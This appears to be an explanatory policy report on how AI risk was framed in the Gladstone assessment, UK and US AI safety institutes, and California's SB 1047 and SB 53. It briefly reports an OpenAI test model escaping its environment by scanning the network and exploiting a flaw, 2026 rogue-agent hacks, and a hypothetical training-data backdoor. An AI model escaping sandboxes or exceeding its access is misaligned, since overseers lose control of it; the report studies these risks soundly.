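The headline of Perrigo's article used the phrase "extinction-level", as did that of Egan's CNN article, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*. Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans* led with loss of control. Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024), written for the insurance trade, led with new kinds of weapons of mass destruction. The assessment gave several reasons for concern, and the two most prominent outlets chose the most frightening one for their headlines. Advocates who mention extinction even briefly can probably expect similar coverage.

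The headlines also stressed that the government had commissioned the report. The commission gave the report an authority that a campaign group's paper would have lacked, but the government did not endorse it. The first page carried a disclaimer, and a State Department official told Egan that the report did not represent the government's views. A White House spokesperson responded by praising President Biden's existing executive order on AI and urging Congress to legislate. Perrigo could not find out whether the bureau had decided to add AI to the risks it monitors, which was the decision the study was supposed to inform.

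Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban training above a threshold without some outside shock. Existing policy used thresholds to decide who had to report to the government. Allen also doubted that a ban on open models would work, because developers might move to Europe. Mowshowitz answered that a reporting threshold would have seemed very unlikely a year or two earlier, and that more shocks were coming. Some came, including the rogue-agent hacks of 2026, but the government responded with voluntary testing and a restriction on one developer, so Allen has been right about the ban so far.

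Some people accepted much of the argument without the extinction claim. Joel Meyer, who had set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force and now worked for a company that sells AI software, called that claim "quite alarmist" in Nextgov's *Former DHS AI official comments on new extinction-level event study*. In the same interview, he said the real dangers were AI weapons in the wrong hands and humans losing control of advanced systems, and he wanted developers to test for misuse and unintended behaviour. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that he doubted AGI would arrive soon but thought the five lines of effort had good ideas, especially for securing the supply chain.

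Dual-rationale advocacy is supposed to work this way. But Meyer, who agreed with the assessment about both dangers, still rejected the strictest part of its remedy. He opposed "onerous restrictions" on frontier AI because he thought they would put the United States at a disadvantage.

Critics found the assessment's survey easier to criticize. The authors had asked some of their technical contacts for the chance that AI would cause "global and irreversible effects" during 2024, and the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Edouard Harris later said on X that they had asked only five to ten people. VentureBeat reported that Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere, endorsed a post that seemed to mock the survey as unscientific. The assessment called the estimates informal and probably biased, but figures that high were bound to attract attention. No such effects occurred in 2024, but that is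 weak evidence against the estimates, because even the highest left an 80% chance that none would.

Mowshowitz, who already agreed that the danger was real, made the more serious complaint that the interview evidence would not convince an informed sceptic. The assessment quoted a few alarmed laboratory employees out of some 200 people consulted, and readers could not tell how common those views were. He did think it would help people who were new to the subject, or who needed a government-backed text before they felt able to take the subject seriously.

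Other critics targeted the report's authors. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, pointed out that Edouard Harris had written on the forum LessWrong that the "paperclip maximizer" was a deep and interesting question. In that thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips destroys everything else to make more of them. Harris had also publicly posted a three-part series on why AI systems might seek power, along with software that Gladstone had built to study the question. He therefore took loss of control seriously before he wrote the assessment, which doesn't make him wrong. But his earlier interest was awkward for a firm that offered officials neutral analysis, because critics could present the security argument as cover for an older belief.

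Jeremie Harris replied that the State Department had asked for a neutral source of technical expertise. He said Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to any organisation with an interest in the outcome.

### The super PAC

Beall made that neutrality harder to defend. He had left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC that launched on 11 March, the day Gladstone published the assessment. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it stays independent of candidates. Beall believed his was the first for AI safety. His co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement, and they described the group as bipartisan.

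Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the super PAC was entirely independent and that Gladstone had no part in the timing. Beall connected the two more closely when he praised Gladstone's paper and said that "now, the real work begins", meaning that Congress needed to pass a first law. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a draft law the same day, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), and explicitly matched it to the fourth line of effort in Gladstone's plan. The draft included permits for developers, monitoring of hardware and emergency powers. The match suggests that the group had seen the plan in advance. A sceptical congressional aide could reasonably have seen a campaign, though none of this shows that the analysis was slanted.

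Americans for AI Safety wanted to make AI safety an important issue in the 2024 elections and get a safety law passed by the end of that year. Congress passed no such law. The money came later, through other groups. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs that favour AI safety. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, had $31.5 million on hand in mid-2026.

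### What happened to the five lines of effort

**Interim safeguards.** The US government was already doing some of what Gladstone recommended. It had restricted chip exports to China since October 2022, and Biden's 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP until Trump rescinded it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two other rules based on computing power. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration later dropped, used 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models to control. Neither rule made training above its threshold illegal, and the European negotiators had settled on their figure before Gladstone published its assessment.

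The United States still has no AI Observatory. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would direct the Pentagon to set up a team to track progress toward AGI in China and other rival countries. The observatory Gladstone proposed would have monitored the whole field, including American companies, where Gladstone thought loss of control was also a danger.

There was more movement on **preparedness** in 2026. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that the Trump administration gave companies a fairly free hand at first, then signalled more caution with two directives in June. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, describes GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where government and industry use AI to find and fix security flaws in critical infrastructure. It deals with cyberattacks whether people or AI systems carry them out. The White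 House task force's October demand for reports of rogue behaviour came closer to the plan's warning system. But the recent hacks explain officials' interest better than a document from 2024 does.

Gladstone's line of effort on research and standards has fared reasonably well, perhaps because it imposes little on companies. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan prioritizes evaluations, national security assessments and research on interpretability (how models work internally), according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* adds that the plan calls for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to help agencies and researchers share ways of testing AI, and for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to speed up work on standards. NIST had published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023,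 before Gladstone finished its work, so Gladstone was partly asking for more of what already existed.

**Domestic law.** The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also conflicted with Gladstone's fourth line of effort. It has one section on removing "onerous regulation" and another on encouraging open models. The Biden administration had not adopted Gladstone's view of open models either. In July 2024 the NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting widely available weights, though it wanted to keep the option for future models.

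Congress has not created a licensing agency. In March 2026, the administration asked Congress for a national AI standard that would override some state laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. Advocates were still drafting binding federal rules in August, when ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposed rules for a handful of the richest developers. These rules would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed them. The proposal is far milder than Gladstone's example, although it would give the government regular confidential information about how far companies have automated their own AI research.

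The Gladstone assessment called for emergency powers to suspend a company's licence or order a general moratorium, with a right for companies to sue for their losses if the government had no good reason. The government did once act in much this way. Fortune's *National Security* reported that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable and Mythos models after the government barred it from giving foreigners access. The government did this without a new AI agency, and the restriction was about who could use the models. The case therefore fits the security half of Gladstone's argument, but it does not show that officials would stop a company because its own model might escape.

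**International law.** No international agency checks compliance with AI safety rules. Gladstone proposed supply-chain controls largely to keep advanced AI from spreading. The nearest American policy is Pax Silica, a US-led effort to work with friendly countries to secure supplies of chips and other AI inputs. But it grew out of competition with China, and the administration is also promoting exports of American AI.

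Some of these measures predate the assessment, and the later ones have more obvious causes, such as hacks and rivalry with China. The assessment drew a lot of attention, but so far no one has shown that it caused any measure to be adopted. It may still have influenced officials in ways they never recorded.

### From a licensing agency to a race with China

Gladstone continued to publicise the security problems its interviews had uncovered. The Washington Times (2024) reported in June that Gladstone had heard of people running experiments with AI models on laptops without proper supervision, and of a laboratory security official who was not concerned about Chinese spying.

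The brothers' next major work focused much more on China. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), they spent a year studying how the United States could run a national project to build superintelligence. They interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured data centres with former special forces operators. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories, and that until the laboratories were secure, a faster American programme would only give China more to steal. The brothers told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that an unredacted version had circulated in the Trump White House.

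Loss of control was still a large part of the argument, but they explained it in terms that a defence official would recognise. They wrote that an AI weapon is useless if it behaves unpredictably, and argued that control and security "aren't separable". A former Israeli cyber operative gave them an example in which the United States builds a superweapon, but a rival has tampered with the training data and left a hidden way to command it. Based on conversations with twelve current or former laboratory researchers, they reported that typical estimates of the chance of losing control of a superintelligence ran from 10% to 80%.

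They also had better evidence than in 2024. In one test, OpenAI had asked a model to retrieve text from a program that had failed to start because of a fault. Without being told to, the model scanned the network, found a weakness, broke out of its test environment and got the text. This gave officials a concrete event to think about, though it did not show that a superintelligence would do the same.

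The proposed remedies had changed more than the list of dangers. The 2024 assessment recommended that a regulator cap American training runs. In 2025 the brothers said that any national project should first secure the laboratories and actively delay China's progress, and they accepted that this could escalate a conflict. They took no position on whether to start such a project. If one began, they wanted the leaders responsible for controlling the system to have a say in decisions about dangerous training runs, and they wanted a way to halt development if control looked too difficult. They also hoped that better intelligence on China would give the United States the option of not building superintelligence.

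The brothers argued that a longer lead over China would leave more time to solve the control problem. That is true if the leading country uses the time for safety work, but a government that has accepted the argument for racing might use it to build superintelligence sooner. The brothers themselves warned that pushing ahead without the right tools could do more harm than good. The 2025 plan is therefore less certain than a cap to address loss of control, though the government of 2025 was far more receptive to it. The changes of subject and president may explain the shift as well as any decision about framing.

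Readers took different things from it. Allen, who had dismissed the 2024 training ban, agreed this time that American AI firms were poorly defended against Chinese intelligence. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) mentioned control and alignment among the dangers of AI, but used Gladstone's findings to show how badly the laboratories guarded their secrets. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed the brothers for The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, saw a warning against the race, though he thought some people would see a plan for winning it. He preferred to try cooperation with China.

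In that interview the brothers described two camps that do not listen to each other. AI safety researchers think superintelligence may be uncontrollable and want everyone to slow down, but they play down how hard it would be to hold China to a deal. National security officials think such a deal is impossible and want to race, which assumes that someone will solve the control problem along the way. The brothers were trying to make each camp face the problem it preferred to ignore. Jeremie Harris said that people who worked on AI policy had told them a few years earlier not to use the term "AGI" with US officials, and he thought such caution was counterproductive.

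By spring 2025, the brothers said, entire government offices were discussing AGI openly, whereas a year and a half earlier they had met only isolated individuals who were unsure what their colleagues thought. They did not credit their own assessment with this change. Edouard Harris said that nearly everyone in government whose work touched on the subject had read or heard about *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 manifesto by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He noted that it had spread among officials with little coverage in the traditional media.

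## How have government AI safety institutes explained their work?

The State Department could disown Gladstone's reasons because they came from a contractor, but an AI safety institute is part of the government. It tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, and senior politicians usually announce its purpose. Britain and the United States each announced an institute in November 2023, and both have since removed "safety" from their institute's name. British ministers kept warning about loss of control after the change, but the American statement creating the renamed body did not mention loss of control.

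### Britain's founding documents

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, met with the European Union at Bletchley Park in England. Their joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), was published by the UK government. It says that the most capable AI models could pose substantial risks through "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", and that there is potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. It does not mention extinction, and it discusses fairness, privacy, bias and economic development at length. Every government could find its own concern in the text, so the signatures show only that none of them objected to the phrase about control.

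The British government was blunter about its new institute. Its launch announcement promised to examine everything from bias and misinformation to what the UK government called "the most unlikely but extreme risk", humanity losing control of AI completely. The founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out four kinds of test:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** whether a model helps people commit cybercrime, make weapons or run disinformation campaigns.
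- **Societal impacts:** bias, discrimination, privacy, and effects on mental health and democracy.
- **System safety and security:** how easily attackers can break a model's safeguards or steal its weights.
- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene. Testers might also track whether AI can help build more powerful AI.

Michelle Donelan, then the responsible minister, admitted in the foreword that some of these risks were "more contentious and polarising" than others. She then quoted the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." This introduced the subject cautiously, but it made loss of control part of the institute's remit, so a later minister who wanted to drop it would have had to do so in public.

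The AI Safety Institute had no power to stop a model's release. Its founding paper ruled out both regulating companies and certifying any system as safe. By February 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers and had started testing models before release (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Misuse came first in its list of what the tests would cover.

### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected in July 2024, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. He announced the change and gave his reasons in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. Near the start he said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He described state-backed hackers and criminals who had stolen $25 million by impersonating bank officials on a video call. He said the institute's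 scientists were studying chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and how AI could undermine human control. Towards the end he warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

The press release issued the same day left this out. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new team on criminal misuse. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He again began with misuse and then warned of risks "from the models themselves", though this time he did not call them catastrophic. DSIT gave Parliament the same warning in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025). Anyone who saw only the press release therefore missed the warning about the models themselves,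 which defence officials and a committee of MPs had received.

Journalists drew opposite conclusions from the UK AI Safety Institute's change of name to the AI Security Institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would stop working on "the risks of AI" to concentrate on cybersecurity and crime. MLex's *UK changes AI 'Safety' to 'Security' Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) said the institute had focused on existential risks and was now adding fraud and child abuse to its remit.

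The word "security" had also changed meaning. The 2023 founding paper used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attack, and "AI safety" to mean preventing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, most of what Kyle described in Munich was still AI safety.

### What happened to bias

The press release stated that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, said the change worried him deeply. AI Now (2025), an American research institute, objected to a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the government turning towards the use of advanced AI in defence, where the systems' vulnerability to cyberattack could endanger national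 security. The government had described the partnership as a way to assess risks, which is different from using AI in defence, but AI Now's concern is a common one about securitisation.

Kyle replied in Munich that the institute's staff were scientists and that deciding what counts as bias was a job for politicians. In his letter, he said his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through its work on AI assurance and a funding competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. According to Fortune (2025), the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus "from the start has been on security".

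Hogarth's reply is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, in which one of the four kinds of test covered biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Kyle's claim that the institute's work "won't change" can be true only if the institute had done little on bias. That is possible for such a small body, and it fits what Kyle said in a video report by Brooksl, that he was changing the name "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". Even so, advocates who worry about discrimination lost a published government commitment, while those who worry about loss of control kept theirs.

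### The American documents

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction. The Commerce Department released the institute's strategic vision in May 2024 and said it rested on two principles: beneficial AI depends on safety, and safety depends on science. Neither principle mentions a particular danger. The announcement also included the argument that "safety fosters innovation", so the Biden administration was already using a reason that business would accept.

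Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American and foreign models, and look for hidden backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. A model that China had built to deceive its users could thus fall within CAISI's remit, but Lutnick did not mention the possibility that an American model might deceive users without anyone intending it.

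Lutnick complained that for too long people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", accusing his predecessors of hiding their real aims behind an accepted reason. Few reasons are more widely accepted than security, but it still drew the suspicion that advocates usually expect when they talk about extinction.

Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, thought the institute's new name marked a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competitiveness. ARI was more hopeful, and its press release, MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Both could be right, because Carvao was describing the government's priorities and the ARI statement was describing the centre's tasks.

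By 2026 neither the British nor the American government's short descriptions were very informative. The British AI Security Institute says its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". The benchmark clause of the White House order of June 2026 refers only to models' "advanced cyber capabilities", which matter whether a criminal or the model itself decides to use them. The British institute gives more detail on the page introducing its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which lists five examples of its research areas: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy.

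| Date | Document | Dangers named, in order | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Misuse, loss of control | "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" |
| November 2023 | British founding paper, list of tests | Misuse, loss of control | "Dual-use capabilities" first, "Loss of control" fourth |
| May 2024 | Core principles of the American strategic vision | Neither | Beneficial AI "depends on AI safety" |
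| 14 February 2025 | Kyle's Munich speech | Misuse, loss of control | Tools "can be misused"; losing control "would be catastrophic" |
| 14 February 2025 | British press release | Misuse only | "cyber-attacks", "fraud and child sexual abuse" |
| 24 February 2025 | Kyle's letter to the committee chair | Misuse, loss of control | "malicious actors", then "the models themselves" |
| 3 June 2025 | American statement creating CAISI | Misuse only | "demonstrable risks" |
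| Late 2025 | British examples of research areas | Misuse, loss of control | "Cyber Misuse" first, "Control" fourth |
| June 2026 | Benchmark clause of Trump's order | Neither by name | "advanced cyber capabilities" |
| 2026 | British mission statement | Neither | "the risks posed by advanced AI" |

Whenever officials named both misuse and loss of control in these documents, they put misuse first. An advocate of leading with accepted reasons would advise this order, but there was also better evidence for misuse. Kyle could point to a theft that had already happened, while in early 2025 he had no comparable example of loss of control.

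### A report that lists everything

The governments at Bletchley also agreed to produce a joint report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. Britain asked Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to lead the writing, and the British institute provided the secretariat. The report summarises existing research and makes no policy recommendations. It covers malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as effects on jobs.

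With a list like this, the writers don't have to choose a lead argument. A minister who cares about fraud can read the part on fraud, and one who doubts that AI could escape control can't dismiss the whole report as being about doomsday. But the list gives little help to a minister who can fund only one programme.

Both in Munich and in his letter, Kyle credited the report with the warning that danger might come from the models themselves. This let him cite an international scientific authority for the stranger of his two warnings, rather than having to present it as his own opinion. It is less clear that the report changed his mind. His institute had been responsible for studying loss of control since 2023 and helped to run the report, so he was partly citing work that his own officials had supported.

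### Money, staff and tests

The two bodies differ most in resources. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The British institute had almost six times as much, which would be a little under $90 million, and more than three times the staff. Britain first gave £100 million to the taskforce that became the institute, and promised in the founding paper to maintain annual funding for the rest of the decade if the need continued. This comparison understates American testing, because the NSA and other agencies also examine models.

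Some of the British institute's money goes to work on loss of control. Three of the five research areas it gives as examples (alignment, control and autonomy) mostly concern what AI systems do of their own accord. The institute is also raising more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers, covering several kinds of risk. Those grants alone exceed CAISI's funding for 2026.

CAISI has kept some expertise in the subject. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that its staff were still testing and researching advanced models much as the centre had under Biden. An outsider could not tell this from Lutnick's statement.

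Both bodies depend on companies for access to their models. The leading developers promised the British taskforce priority access in 2023. The American institute signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Under its new name, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The Commerce Department then deleted the web page about the new agreements without explanation.

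The British institute's tests seem to have found more than CAISI's. Transformer checked the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and found several vulnerabilities credited to the British institute and none to CAISI, though CAISI may have reported problems that the companies did not publish. Transformer also found that CAISI had little influence on the government's decision to restrict Mythos and Fable, even though it seems to have tested a model a few days earlier. Advisers close to the president fought among themselves over that decision.

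CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). This turnover would make it hard for any agency to plan a long research programme.

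### Did the security label protect the work?

Britain's Labour government took office in July 2024, and the institute continued its work on loss of control under the new government for seven months before Kyle removed the word "safety" from its name. The new name therefore cannot explain why the government kept the work.

The new name might have helped the institute afterwards. Days before Kyle's announcement, US Vice President JD Vance had told an AI summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Fortune thought Kyle's statement sounded very similar to warnings against being too risk-averse about AI. A British institute that needed American companies' models had good reason to avoid the word "safety", which the new administration disliked. But nobody has produced evidence that anyone planned to cut the research on loss of control, so we cannot say that the new name saved that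 research.

The security label may have given the institute better connections. It now works with the Home Office as well as defence scientists, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, as interim director. It has since moved from the technology department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. According to Transformer, the institute has more influence across government than CAISI. Some of that influence probably comes from its expertise and larger budget, which it began building under its old name.

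Britain's AI Safety Institute still included loss of control in its public list of research after it was renamed the AI Security Institute. How its staff spend their time would be better evidence of its priorities, since a new criminal misuse team could draw researchers away from slower work on alignment without any minister announcing it.

The US institute's new name did not include "security", but security became the main official reason for testing. This became awkward for CAISI when Trump's June 2026 order put the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of the classified benchmark and required them only to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director. At about the same time, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the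 Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story. If advocates persuade a government that testing is a matter of national security, it may well give the testing to national security agencies.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, tried to reverse the pause. In a letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's published research helped American companies and exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. He praised the NSA and asked the administration to let both bodies do their work. He gave only reasons that a Republican White House already accepted, and loss of control was not one of them. Even if the White House had taken his advice, it would have had no particular reason to protect CAISI's research on alignment.

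Publication has resumed only in part. In August the White House settled the details of its voluntary tests of AI models' hacking ability (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). In September, CBS News reported that the administration had still not released them (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to check the government's standards, and NIST to publish the criteria for companies that receive early access.

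In November, NIST invited comments on draft guidance from the centre, whose initials it now writes as CAISSI. The new initials followed the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), which announced that "super intelligence" would replace "artificial intelligence" in official use. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers how to measure uplift, which usually means how much more people can do with a model than without one. Such measurements are mainly useful for judging misuse and provide little information about what a model would do without a person directing it.

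Advocates of openness could point out that Britain named loss of control from the start and still studies it. Advocates of leading with accepted reasons could reply that Britain's institute has "security" in its name and is thriving. Both explanations fit, because there are only two countries to compare and the American institute was renamed five months after a change of president. It is clearer that bias was displaced, since British ministers explicitly removed it from their institute's remit.

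No law yet sets out CAISI's tasks. In late June 2026, a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the centre's existing role into statute and raise its funding to $20 million. That was the most House rules then allowed, but it is less than a quarter of what the British institute has. The bill would also make it harder for a White House to abolish the centre quietly.

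## What happened to laws that name both misuse and loss of control?

Laws on dangerous AI have to specify which dangers they cover, so their definitions are a useful test of dual-rationale advocacy. If naming loss of control puts off the people who pass and sign laws, bills that name it should fail or lose the phrase before they pass. The American record is mixed. President Biden's short-lived 2023 executive order named loss of control. California's governor vetoed a bill that dealt with it indirectly, then a year later signed one that names it explicitly.

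### The 2023 executive order

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The definition gave three examples of how a model could pose such a risk: by making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

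A model that lies to its operators clearly fits the last example. A model that helps a criminal hide from the authorities might fit too, because the clause does not specify who is evading whom. The Washington national security think tank CNAS (2023) described all three examples as national security risks. The order's opening statement of purpose and its eight guiding principles discuss fraud, bias, jobs, privacy and security, but not AI escaping human control. The drafters had put loss of control under an accepted label, "dual-use", which officials already used for goods with both civilian and military uses.

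The order's reporting rule for very large training runs applied whether or not a model had shown any sign of deception. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through an order whose title the Congressional Research Service gives as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The revocation suggests that safety rules set by executive order are easily undone, but it is poor evidence that anyone objected to the clause on human control, because Trump cancelled many of Biden's orders together.

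### SB 1047 and the charge of science fiction

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to guard against "critical harm", a term that covered weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes that a model commits with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and other harms of similar gravity.

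Several duties in the bill dealt with loss of control, although the definition did not use those words. Before starting to train a model, a developer had to be able to shut it down completely. If a model did something no user had asked for, and this raised the risk of critical harm, the developer had to tell the attorney general within 72 hours. The same applied if a model's weights escaped. However, the bill's opening findings gave only weapons and cyberattacks as examples of the danger.

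The version that passed required much more than the annual safety reports Soares remembered. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and, from 2026, would have required them to hire an independent auditor every year.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat and her party's senior member on the House science committee, asked Wiener to put the bill aside. Her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), said the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Her more practical objection was that the bill tied liability to a developer's judgement of whether a model might cause critical harm, though no standard test let developers judge this with confidence. Any law about events that have not happened faces this difficulty.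 A court can examine a collapsed bridge and ask what the engineer should have done, but under this bill regulators would have to judge precautions against a disaster nobody has seen.

Other critics said the bill wrote the precautionary principle into law. A coalition letter from the International Center for Law and Economics (2024) complained that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. That complaint concerned an earlier draft, and the final bill required developers to take "reasonable care".

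Wiener (2024) answered Lofgren four days later in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He wrote that the risks in "Terminator" scenarios "are not the focus of this legislation", whatever people thought of them. He was worried about new pathogens and about cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks, and he pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons as a potential threat from their models. He listed nine other California bills that dealt with deepfakes, discrimination and similar harms. On the missing standards, he argued that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never pass anything.

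Wiener kept to this line. In KQED's *California Blinks*, he says the bill concerned harms that people were already trying to cause and was "not science fiction at all". After the veto, his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* described a bill against cyberattacks, weapons and "automated crime", of which only the last hints at AI acting by itself.

Wiener defended a bill about both misuse and loss of control almost entirely with reasons about misuse, but opponents still attacked it for being about extinction. Leading with accepted reasons did not stop them from finding that connection in public documents, including what his allies had written. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an official analysis for legislators, opened by quoting AI company employees who warned of loss of control and possible human extinction.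 One of the bill's three sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister group had organised a well-known public statement on extinction risk in 2023.

### The veto

In May 2024 the California Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. Wiener weakened the bill in August after hearing from industry. According to Bustamante's summary for a European legal newsletter, Wiener dropped a proposed state division for frontier models and the penalty for perjury. KQED reported that he also gave up a provision letting the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe occurred. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 to 16. When it returned to the Senate, the vote was 30 to 9, with more senators opposed than in May despite the concessions.

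Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. But he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. Regulating only the largest, he argued, could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he thought its rules were not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

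Newsom's complaint about evidence resembles Lofgren's, and he contrasted SB 1047 with bills he had signed on "specific, known risks". But he never mentioned extinction or existential risk, and a veto message is a public justification and may leave out what mattered most. OpenAI and Meta had opposed the bill. In the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024), he says of California's AI industry, "I want to maintain our dominance", but also speaks of a responsibility to address the "more extreme concerns". The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested to KQED that officials who could not judge the technical arguments might have found a veto safer after so many warnings from industry.

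### What changed in SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law. The federal FRONTIER Act later closely followed the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

| | 2023 order | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Creation or use that "results in mass casualties" | "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing them |
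| Cyberattacks | "powerful offensive cyber operations" | Attacks on critical infrastructure by a model or with its "precise instructions" | Attacks by a model with "no meaningful human oversight" |
| AI acting on its own | "evasion of human control or oversight" | Crimes committed with "limited human oversight" | Serious crimes with "no meaningful human oversight"; "evading the control" of developer or user |
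| Harm threshold | "serious risk" to security, the economy, or public health or safety | Mass casualties or, except for weapons, $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
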